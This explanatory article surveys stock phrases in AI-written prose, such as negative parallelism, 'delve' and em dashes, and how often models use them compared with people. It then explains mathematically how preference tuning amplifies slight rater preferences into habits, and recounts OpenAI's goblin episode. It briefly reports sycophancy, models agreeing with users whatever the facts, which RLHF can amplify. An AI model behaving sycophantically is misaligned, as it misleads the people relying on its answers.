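# Stock phrases in AI-written prose: where they come from and how readers recognise them

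## What are the stock phrases of machine-written prose, and how are the models that write them trained?

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, one small chunk at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. People who read a lot of their output soon notice that it returns to the same wordings and the same sentence shapes, whatever the subject. A *stock phrase* is a wording or sentence pattern of this kind, one that models use far more often than human writers do. Here are some invented specimens:

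- The new library is not just a building. It's a promise to the next generation.
- The festival weaves a vibrant tapestry of music, food, and community.
- Honest caveat: these figures cover only one year.

The library sentence is a *negative parallelism*, which rejects X to assert Y. The festival sentence puts two stock words, "vibrant" and "tapestry", before a list of three. The caveat opens with an announcement, a label for the kind of remark that follows.

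All of this is correct English, and people wrote this way long before machines did. The phrases become conspicuous when they recur without much reason. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, similarly define a "verbal tic" as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They warn that a raw count can mislead, since a technical term often needs repeating and reassurance may suit someone who has just shared a personal problem.

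### The inventory

The fullest catalogue is Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, which volunteer editors compiled from passages that contributors had added to the encyclopedia. The editors group single words by model generation. For 2023 to mid-2024, the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, they list "delve", "tapestry", "testament", "intricate" and fifteen others. By mid-2025, with GPT-5, the list had shrunk to "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing". Use of "delve" declined during 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The 27 words and phrases that Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tracked for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* include "key", "essential" and "significant", which are so ordinary that a reader can infer nothing from one occurrence.

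The Wikipedia editors also noticed that models avoid the plain verb "is", writing instead that a gallery "serves as" an exhibition space and "features" four rooms. Models also list adjectives or short phrases in threes, which the editors think makes a superficial analysis look more comprehensive. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the editors observe that models use em dashes (—) where people would more likely use commas, parentheses or colons.

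Announcements are harder to list because almost any phrase can serve as one. "Honest caveat" is typical of Claude, whose compressed, jargon-heavy working English is nicknamed *Claudish*. In *LLM cliché highlighter*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) presents a small tool that marks ten common patterns in pasted text, including "sit with that" and "you already know". Wu and colleagues would add routine praise of the user's question and generic reassurance. They distinguish these from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts, because counting phrases doesn't show whether what the model endorsed was true.

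Negative parallelism is the best known of the patterns and has outlasted most of the others. The journalist Will Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, found no sign of it abating, three years after "delve" became a joke. It comes in many forms:

| Form | Invented example | What happens to X |
|---|---|---|
| It's not X, it's Y | It's not a delay, it's a reset. | Y replaces it |
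| not X but Y | The problem is not the price but the wait. | Y replaces it |
| not just X but Y | She runs not just the shop but the whole street. | X stands and Y adds to it |
| Y, not X | The town needs buses, not slogans. | Y replaces it |
| Y rather than X | The chapter covers methods rather than results. | Y replaces it |
| No A, no B, just C | No forms, no queues, just answers. | C replaces both |
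| X? No. Y. | A setback? No. A beginning. | Y replaces it |

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, sort contrastive phrases by grammar into substitution connectives ("rather than", "instead of", "as opposed to"), outright negation ("not X but Y", "X, not Y") and emphatic pivots ("not only X but Y", "it's not X, it's Y"). The distinction matters when counting these phrases, because a writer or a model can stop using one form and keep using a similar one. Chinese readers also complain about *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin for "not X, but Y", which Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied in five commercial models in *Not X, but When*.

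### An old figure with several names

Oremus found three negative parallelisms in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* alone, including "The fault, dear Brutus, is not in our stars, but in ourselves" and "I come to bury Caesar, not to praise him." Cicero, prosecuting the corrupt governor Verres in 70 BC, used four in one sentence. In Charles Duke Yonge's translation, *In C. Verrem* (1903), he calls Verres "not only a thief, but a wholesale robber" and goes on to adultery, sacrilege and murder, each time following one charge with a worse one. Advertisers have used the figure too, as in DiGiorno's 1990s slogan for its frozen pizza, "It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno."

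Scholars have several names for it, and each fits only some of the forms.

*Antithesis* sets two contrary ideas side by side in matching grammar. It doesn't have to reject either one, as in Dickens's "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times."

In *correctio*, or *epanorthosis* in Greek, speakers correct their own words. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, an ancient Latin handbook quoted in The Joyce Project's *Figure of speech*, defines it as retracting what one has said and replacing it with something more suitable. The entry *Epanorthosis* in the 1771 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica gives an example from St Paul, who claims to have laboured harder than all the other apostles and then takes it back: "yet not I, but the grace of God".

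*Metalinguistic negation*, a term from the linguist Laurence Horn, means rejecting the wording or degree of a statement. Someone who says "It's not warm, it's boiling" agrees that the water is at least warm but thinks "warm" is too weak a word.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) argues that epanorthosis is the right name for the chatbot habit. Its Latin example is Cicero on the conspirator Catiline, who still lives: "Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." It also cites Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, who observed that apparent second thoughts make a speech sound unprepared and the speaker less calculating. But the name fits the chatbot habit rather loosely, because Cicero and Paul had really said what they went on to correct. In one of Boggia's modern examples, "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", nobody has mentioned a course until the speaker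 denies it.

Peng and colleagues base their whole analysis on that difference. They use the term *corrective negation*, and they ask two things about each use: whether the context had made X a live alternative, and whether rejecting it tells the reader anything new. X can be live without anyone having asserted it, as long as the context gives a reason to consider it. Their example is a diagnosis of a slow computer, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" (the processor is fine and the disk is slow). The correction is useful if the user has just reported that a faster processor did not help. It is unprompted if nobody has mentioned the processor, and repetitive if the answer has already ruled the processor out. In either of these last two cases it is an *optional use*, correct but unnecessary. Peng and colleagues reserve the label "defective" for uses that get a fact wrong, misstate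 someone's position or otherwise mislead the reader.

Oremus found that people had not yet agreed on a name for all the forms in the table. A product manager at OpenAI called them "contrastive phrasing", but the most common term he came across was "negative parallelism", despite its clumsiness.

### How a model learns to write

Models are trained in stages, each using a different kind of text or signal. Explanations for stock phrases differ mainly over which stage causes them.

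Developers first train a network to predict each next *token*, a word or a piece of one, in an enormous quantity of existing text, including books, academic papers, patent filings and especially web pages. The network gives each possible token a probability, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting *base model* can continue any text in the same manner, but it makes a poor assistant and may follow a question with more questions. Since its sources include Shakespeare and the pizza advertisement, a base model can produce negative parallelism, presumably about as often as its sources do.

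*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) works much like pretraining, but developers use example conversations, each a request followed by a good answer, and the model learns to imitate the answers. People or other models can write these answers. If another model wrote them, the new model may pick up its turns of phrase as well as its helpfulness.

*Preference tuning* trains a model on comparisons between answers. A judge looks at two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The judge may be a person or a language model, called an *AI judge*. Zamaraeva and colleagues list public collections of both kinds. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, while people rated those in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Developers can use such pairs in two ways.

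- In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they first train a second network, the *reward model*, to give any answer a score in line with the judgements. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), they skip the reward model and adjust the assistant itself, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

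Either way the verdict falls on the whole answer. Nobody marks the sentence that won it.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses automatic checks rather than opinions to reward a model. The model attempts problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and earns a reward when its final number is right or its code passes the tests. The quality of its wording does not directly affect the reward.

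Tülu 3, an open model, follows this order. Its developers published a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, so outsiders can see what each stage did to its prose. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude disclose much less and may repeat or mix the stages, so researchers can only infer that what they learn from open checkpoints also applies to commercial models.

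### Reasoning text

Many current models write at some length before they answer. In this *reasoning text*, a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes drops it. Users of commercial models usually see at most a summary of it.

In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains that a model's hidden reasoning is ordinary text. GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, first produces a special marker that opens an "analysis" channel. It writes its reasoning there, closes the channel, and produces another marker that opens the "final" channel. Software outside the model reads the markers and sends the two parts to different places. The model writes both parts in a single sequence, so it predicts the answer from text that includes the reasoning. It learns in training to keep the reasoning out of the answer, but this can fail. Ronacher has seen older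 models, with their reasoning switched off, write their reasoning into a command-line tool instead.

Wu and colleagues nonetheless want researchers to annotate reasoning text and answers separately, because little can be learned about one from a phrase that recurs in the other.

### The two leading hypotheses

According to the *preference hypothesis*, raters and AI judges preferred answers that contained these phrases, perhaps because rejecting a weak description for a better one seems nuanced. Preference tuning would then have trained the models to use the phrases routinely.

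If that is right, stock phrases should be about as common in a base model's output as in human writing, and should become more common during preference tuning. RLVR should add few more. Chatbots that never wrote reasoning text, including those of 2023, should also overuse stock phrases.

According to the *reasoning hypothesis*, rejecting candidates and flagging doubts helps a model work through a problem ("the error isn't in the parser, it's in the cache"), so training that rewards correct results makes such phrasing frequent in its reasoning text. Because the same network writes the answer, the phrasing also appears there, even when the reader had never considered the rejected possibility.

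If this account is right, the phrases should be rare before RLVR and become more common during it. They should appear in reasoning text before or at the same time as in answers, and models that don't reason before answering should be largely free of them. The rise should come after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model.

The two accounts can both be true, of different phrases or even of the same one. SFT also makes it harder to tell them apart by when a habit appears in training. If an older model picked up the habit from preference tuning, a newer model that imitates its answers could show the same habit straight after SFT, before any preference tuning of its own.

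## How much more often do models use these phrases than people do?

The ratio varies with the phrase, the model and the kind of writing. Researchers have found that models use negative parallelism anywhere from a fifth as often as people to about eighteen times as often, and a few very specific patterns about a hundred times as often.

Some of these researchers had models write texts and counted the phrases in them. Others counted phrases in documents that people and companies published under their own names. The second method can show that a phrase is spreading, but not how often models use it, because nobody knows which passages a model wrote.

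### "Rather than" in research papers

The most detailed English study covers papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 papers from 2019, before researchers wrote with chatbots, with 1,821 from January to September 2026. "Rather than" rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it at least once rose from 36% to 94%.

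A switch from synonyms could explain less than a tenth of the rise in "rather than", since "instead of" fell only from 0.165 to 0.105 and "as opposed to" from 0.025 to 0.007. The emphatic "not only X but Y" rose by only half, from 0.079 to 0.119.

These papers list people as authors, but models probably helped write many of them. To get text that was certainly written by models, the team gave each model the title and abstract of a real paper and asked it to write a whole paper of about 6,400 words in the style of the field's main conferences. The instructions contained no contrastive phrases, though some of the abstracts may have. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

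| Writer | Papers from 2019 | Papers from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

The GPT figures are based on 200 papers from each year. The Claude figures are based on a subset of about 45 papers from each year, whose original authors had rates of 0.07 and 1.11.

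The phrase was about eighteen times as common in GPT-6 Sol's writing as in the 2019 papers, but only about twice as common as in the 2026 papers. Its rate in the Claude models' writing was at least ten times that of the 2019 papers and roughly equal to that of the 2026 papers. Most of the difference between the two comparisons comes from the human rate, which rose almost tenfold.

GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" at close to the human rate of 2019, as did Tülu 3, an open model from the same period. Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers. That fits the reasoning hypothesis, but the models also differ in age and presumably in most of their training. GPT-4o's papers were also far shorter than requested, averaging under 1,500 words, and it may still have overused other forms.

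Even within one model, the result can depend on which form is counted. GPT-4o reviewed each first draft critically, and the model that had written the draft revised it in response. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers from 2026, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, while its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. The two forms together became slightly more common, but the revisions would have looked like an improvement if only "rather than" had been counted.

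### False matches

Researchers usually count these phrases with search patterns that match particular words and punctuation. "Rather than" is easy to find, but a pattern for "X, not Y" has to match a comma followed by "not". It may therefore also match "When the data are noisy, not every model converges", which doesn't reject one thing in favour of another.

Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol check 50 matches for each pattern in each set of papers. Every match for "rather than" was genuine. For "X, not Y", 94% were genuine in the 2026 papers but only 38% in the 2019 papers, partly because text extracted from PDF files is messy. The raw rate of "X, not Y" rose fourfold, from 0.049 to 0.201 per 1,000 words. Adjusted for the share of genuine matches, it rose about tenfold, from about 0.019 to 0.189, a steeper rise than that of "rather than". In a smaller check, a person judged 35% of the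 2019 matches and 75% of the 2026 matches genuine, which would make the rise about ninefold. The team did not estimate how many real cases the patterns missed.

Boggia found an even larger imbalance when testing an Italian search for "not X but Y" against passages that two people had labelled by hand. In text written by models, 82% of the matches were real examples of the pattern, compared with only 17% in text written by people, who often use "but" for an ordinary contrast. At those rates, if the search found ten matches in each kind of text, the raw counts would be equal even though about eight of the models' matches and two of the people's were real.

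### Speeches, essays and everyday answers

People's use of the figure also varies greatly with what they are writing. Boggia measured this in English, using a human sample for each of seven genres. The oratory came from speakers such as Lincoln and Jefferson, the argument from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, and the informal answers from the website Stack Exchange before 2022. Three sizes of Claude then wrote short texts in the same genres, from prompts that mentioned no rhetorical figure.

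To compare the two, Boggia defines an *Epanorthosis Index*. For a genre g it is

EI(g) = D(g) / H(g),

where D is the number of uses per 10,000 words in the models' text and H is the same figure for people. An index of 1 means that models use the figure as often as people do in that genre.

| Genre | People | Claude models | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
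| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

Mill used the figure of speech about fourteen times as often as the encyclopedia writers did. Comparing a chatbot's speeches with human encyclopedia articles would therefore produce a large ratio that had little to do with whether a machine wrote the text.

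The models used these phrases more often than people did in oratory and less often in informal answers. The excess in oratory came from the two larger models, Sonnet at 37 and Opus at 46, while the smallest, Haiku, matched the human rate at 15. To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, Boggia shuffled the labels "human" and "model" among the passages 5,000 times. A gap as large appeared in 3% of the shuffles for oratory and 5% for informal answers, which researchers often accept as significant.

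But there were seven genres, and seven independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 30% of the time even if models and people did not differ. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.7%, and neither result is close to meeting that. Boggia therefore calls both suggestive.

The comparison for oratory is also limited, because the models' sample was only 17 passages of a few hundred words each and the human speeches are at least a century old. The finding that models use these phrases less than people do in informal answers is particularly doubtful. If the English search picked up as many false matches in human text as the Italian one did, people's true rate would be well below 8.2 and the gap might disappear. The same error would mean that the measured gap in oratory, where models use the phrases more,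 understates the real one.

### Answers in Mandarin

Peng and colleagues collected 5,285 answers to 1,061 ordinary chatbot requests in Chinese from versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen. All five models used *bushi X, ershi Y* more than people did, at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate per Chinese character. The team averaged the rates over four kinds of task (professional questions, general questions, Chinese comprehension and writing) so that no one kind of text would dominate.

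They also broke density down into three parts:

density = 10,000 × A × B / L

Here A is the share of answers that contain the phrase, B is the average number of uses in those answers, and L is the average answer length. The density can therefore be high because a model uses the phrase once in many answers or because it repeats the phrase in a few. Shorter answers also raise the density.

The human baseline is the weak part of the comparison. It consists of posts from online communities, examination answers, student essays and role-play dialogue, written in response to different prompts from the ones the models received. The search also counted versions without a comma and versions spread over two sentences in human text, but not in the models' answers. This difference inflates the human count, so it should make the published gap narrower than the true one.

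The human texts also contained only 38 matches, five of them quotations or remarks about language. With so few matches, chance could easily move the human rate by a third in either direction, which would change every model's ratio. A model at 9.2 times the human density would still be far above the human rate after such a shift, but it is less certain that the model at 2.5 times uses these phrases more often than people do.

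### Web articles, and differences between models

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, avoids some of these problems by matching topics and using human text from before ChatGPT. Druck and two colleagues at the agency took 10,000 web articles and had nine models write an article on each topic. They found nearly 13,000 words, phrases and fill-in-the-blank patterns that a model used at least twice as often as people did.

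GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing" at 12 times the human rate. This category is broader than negative parallelism. According to Zamaraeva and colleagues, it includes "rather than", "not just" and "not simply", but also "does not", which is often plain negation. Some narrower patterns have higher ratios. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people. For Claude Opus 5.5, Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026) reports ratios of 98 for "is more than a … it", 32 for "rather than simply" and 13 for "not only about". High ratios are easiest to reach with patterns people rarely use, so readers may still see these patterns only occasionally.

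Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask it to sound human or avoid clichés. The figures therefore describe the models' default style in one genre, and they might differ with another prompt.

The human writing in a comparison can have a default style too. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) compared the magazine's own articles with versions written by four companies' models, then checked the results against journalism from CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Without that check, it might have mistaken the absence of The Economist's house style for a habit of the models.

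Druck's team found that 65% of the overused expressions were specific to one family of models. Astra tended to use corrective phrases, Claude Opus 5 superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro formal transitions such as "furthermore". Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that researchers there could identify with 97% accuracy which model had written a text, based on characteristic word choices.

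Oremus reports that researchers at Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting machine-written text, estimate that models write "not just X but Y" three times as often as people do. This is much lower than Graphite's estimate, but the two need not conflict, since Pangram's covers one form in AI writing generally and Graphite's covers a group of phrases in one model. Oremus does not say which texts or models Pangram compared, so it is hard to give Pangram's estimate much weight.

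### Company documents and the open web

The business magazine Barron's searched for "it's not just X, it's Y" in large American companies' press releases, regulatory filings and transcripts of calls with analysts, using the document library of AlphaSense, a research service. It found about 46 documents with the phrase in 2022, about 49 in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025, according to The Decoder. One was a shareholder letter from Citizens Financial Group, quoted by Fortune (2026): "Our ship is not just on the horizon—it is coming in." The company told Barron's that its communications staff use AI assistance.

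The timing fits the spread of chatbots in corporate offices. But these are counts of documents, not adjusted for how many documents the library held each year or how long they were. It's also impossible to tell from the counts whether a sentence was written by a model or by an executive who had picked up the habit.

Bestvater and colleagues found that negative parallelism on web pages rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026, which they describe as nearly tripling. Two thirds of that increase had happened by mid-2023, when the rate was 1.88. After that, the rate rose by only about a quarter. According to the notes to Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, the series includes only pages published after November 2022, so the first sample probably contained few pages and its low rate may be partly due to chance.

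Another problem with counting phrases in recent text is that models wrote much of it. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* uses three AI detectors to estimate that 36% of new online articles were primarily AI-generated within a year of ChatGPT's release, and about half from early 2025 onward. Anyone who treats these online articles as a sample of human writing will underestimate how much model writing differs from it.

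Even text that people produced themselves may have changed. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research led by Hiromu Yakura, which found that "delve", "meticulous" and other words that ChatGPT overuses became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Text from before 2022 avoids both problems, but topics and fashions may have changed since then, so researchers have to choose which source of error to accept.

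### "Delve" and the excess-vocabulary method

Researchers concentrated on single words before negative parallelism drew much attention. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues developed the *excess-vocabulary method*, modelled on estimates of excess deaths in an epidemic. They measured how common each word was each year in abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 onward. They then extended each word's pre-2023 trend and compared the projection with the word's actual use. According to a news report quoted on Suzanne's Mom's Blog, "delves" appeared in 25 times as many papers in 2024 as projected, and "showcasing" and "underscores" in nine times as many.

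Kobak's team also used the surplus to estimate how many authors were using models. According to Boggia's summary, a language model had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, and about 40% in some subsets. The 13.5% figure is a minimum because the surplus doesn't include abstracts that a model rewrote without using any of the surging words.

The method doesn't require samples of machine writing or a judgement about which papers people wrote. But a word can also surge for other reasons, such as a new disease or a fashionable topic. The method also works only for words that models still overuse, and Wikipedia's editors noticed that "delve" was already declining in 2024.

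By September 2026 the newest models had largely stopped overusing the best-known stock words. Druck's team found that GPT-6 Astra used a group of them, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers did. Such words have lasted longer on the web. The combined rate of the 27 words that Bestvater and colleagues tracked there peaked at 28 per 10,000 words in mid-2025 and had fallen only to 26 by early 2026, still more than twice the early 2023 rate.

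Some stock phrases have faded, but others have replaced them. Graphite counted 2,548 overused words and patterns in Claude Opus 5.5, only 4% fewer than in Opus 5, although the overall mix of words was closer to human writing. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5.

Use of the em dash has changed fastest. Franzen reports that Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 only 0.015. Over a longer period, the rate in essays from leading Substack newsletters rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in the first months of 2026 (Brewster, 2026).

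## How can a slight preference among raters become a fixed habit?

Preference tuning can turn a preference for a phrase so slight that raters would hardly notice it into a large increase in how often the model writes that phrase. Two formulas explain why. The first converts raters' choices into scores, and the second converts scores into probabilities.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually build reward models on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

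P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To estimate rewards from choices, developers in effect run the formula backwards:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of comparisons that A wins. Suppose raters see pairs of equally good answers, one with a certain stock phrase and one without, and choose the one with the phrase 55% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

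This number doesn't measure how strongly raters feel. It would be 0.20 whether every rater was nearly indifferent or 55% of them loved the phrase and 45% hated it.

### From scores to probabilities

Preference tuning then trains the model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the checkpoint after SFT. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The smaller β is, the further the model can move for a given gain in reward.

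In the simplest case, only the phrase affects the reward, and it adds an amount Δ. Let q₀ be the share of answers that contain the phrase before tuning and q the share afterwards. Training then maximises

qΔ − β [ q ln(q / q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)) ]

The first term is the reward from using the phrase, and the second is the penalty for having changed. The best q is the point where a small further increase would cost as much as it gained:

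ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) = Δ / β

Tuning multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(Δ/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the general form in *Direct Preference Optimization*, where the new probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the calculation applies to both.

With Δ = 0.20 and β = 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold. A phrase that started in 5% of answers (odds of 1 to 19) ends up in about 28% (odds of 7.4 to 19). With β = 0.05, the odds rise 55-fold and the share reaches about 74%. The table gives the final share for other preferences, starting from 5%.

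| How often raters choose the phrase | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.7% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 51% | 7% | 10% | 74% |
| 55% | 28% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 75% | 99% | almost 100% |

These values of β are realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that start out equally likely, a model tuned with β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

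Slocum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to synonyms. Even if raters hardly care which of two words appears in a sentence, the optimal model would nearly always use one of them, provided that β is small enough and raters have at least a slight preference. If both words start out equally likely and raters choose one 51% of the time, the model would use that word 60% of the time with β = 0.1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.01.

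They also saw this kind of repetition in practice. They tuned a small open model with DPO and asked it many times for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. It often gave the doctor the same name, and both stories they print are about a Dr. Amelia.

This sharpening is often useful. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer to a question, developers want the model to give it far more than 60% of the time. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, probably largely by mistake, and overweighting the majority removes some of that noise. But training also overweights the majority when raters disagree only because they have different tastes in wording.

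The effect also compounds with repeated tuning. If developers tune a model with β = 0.1, take the result as the new starting point and tune again with the same preference, the phrase rises from 5% to 28% and then to 74%.

### What the calculation leaves out

In real answers a phrase comes with other qualities, such as length, tone and accuracy, that also affect the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that allows for this. They were studying models' agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

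change in share = q₀ (1 − q₀) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's answers that have the feature, m₀ is the average over the answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In the example above, m₁ is 7.44, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.32, so the share rises by 23 percentage points, from 5% to 28%.

A phrase can therefore spread even if it adds nothing to the reward itself. If the starting model tends to use it in answers that raters like for other reasons, m₁ is larger than m₀, and the phrase becomes more common along with the qualities the raters liked.

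A phrase can spread even when the answers containing it are worse on average, because the exponential gives so much weight to the best ones. Suppose all answers without the phrase have a reward of 0, while one in ten answers with it has a reward of 0.5 and the rest have −0.1. Answers with the phrase then average −0.04, but with β = 0.1 the phrase would still go from 5% of answers to 44%.

Because of the factor q₀, tuning can't amplify what the starting model never writes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however much raters would have liked it. Base models can already produce negative parallelism, so tuning can amplify it.

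The same mathematics applies wherever the reward comes from. In RLVR, a phrase that tends to accompany correct solutions would also become more common, so the mathematics is equally compatible with the reasoning and preference hypotheses.

The percentages in the table are rough guides at best because they rest on two further assumptions. The first is that training reaches the optimum, though real training stops after a limited number of steps and may never get there. The second is that each request is separate, so a reward for one kind of request doesn't change answers to other kinds. In a real model, the same network answers every request, and a habit can spread from one kind to another.

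### Why judging pairs misses repetition

A rater compares two answers to one request and can't see how often the model uses a phrase in its other answers, so raters may not turn against a phrase as it spreads. Someone who reads twenty answers a day would meet the phrase about once a day at the starting rate of 5% and about fifteen times a day at 74%, while a rater could see the same pair of answers at either rate.

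Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that "rather than" became common in this way. They are particularly interested in disavowals, in which a writer mentions a stronger claim to decline it, as in "we see this as a first step rather than a full solution". One disavowal in a short answer may strike a rater as careful and honest. The construction becomes a problem when it recurs throughout a paper, and then throughout a field's papers, but nobody judges either as a whole during training.

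Raters can see repetition within a single answer. If they dislike answers that use the phrase five times, a reward model can learn to score those answers lower. But it scores each answer separately, and training maximises the average of those scores, which does not reflect how often the model uses the phrase across conversations. The penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages large changes in general, but it applies equally to changes that readers would welcome.

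A person who rates hundreds of pairs may grow tired of a phrase and start to mark it down. Once raters choose the answer with the phrase less than half the time, the same training that spread the phrase makes it rarer. An AI judge that starts each comparison afresh can't respond to this repetition, because it doesn't see the earlier pairs. And when nearly every answer contains the phrase, few pairs offer a choice between an answer with it and one without it.

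Developers can judge larger sets of answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to each request and groups those with the highest and lowest rewards. It then picks the most unusual high-scoring answer for the model to imitate and the most typical low-scoring answer for it to avoid. One measure of how typical an answer is is how often its words appear across the set. This should catch a word like "tapestry", but probably not a sentence pattern that the model fills with different words each time.

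Slocum and colleagues instead change the penalty so that developers can reward variety separately from closeness to the starting model. At one setting, the model's answers would match the split among raters, apart from the starting model's influence. In practice, quality fell before that setting was reached, and an intermediate one worked best.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains how a particular reward led the company's models to start putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

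The company first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither word seemed common enough to be alarming.

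A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures rose even more. This time staff found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

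The instructions for the Nerdy setting could explain part of this, since they told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". But goblins had been increasing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage, so outsiders can't put it into the formula.

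That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy answers to the others.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of spread in two small open models. They used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all mentioned goblins, and varied the accompanying instructions. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the models mentioned goblins in 56% and 60% of answers under that instruction, and in 39% and 51% under others. The habit spread much less after training with persona instructions, when goblins appeared in 64% of answers under the trained persona and 0.4% elsewhere. One of the instructions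 was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit it produced was also almost entirely confined to that instruction.

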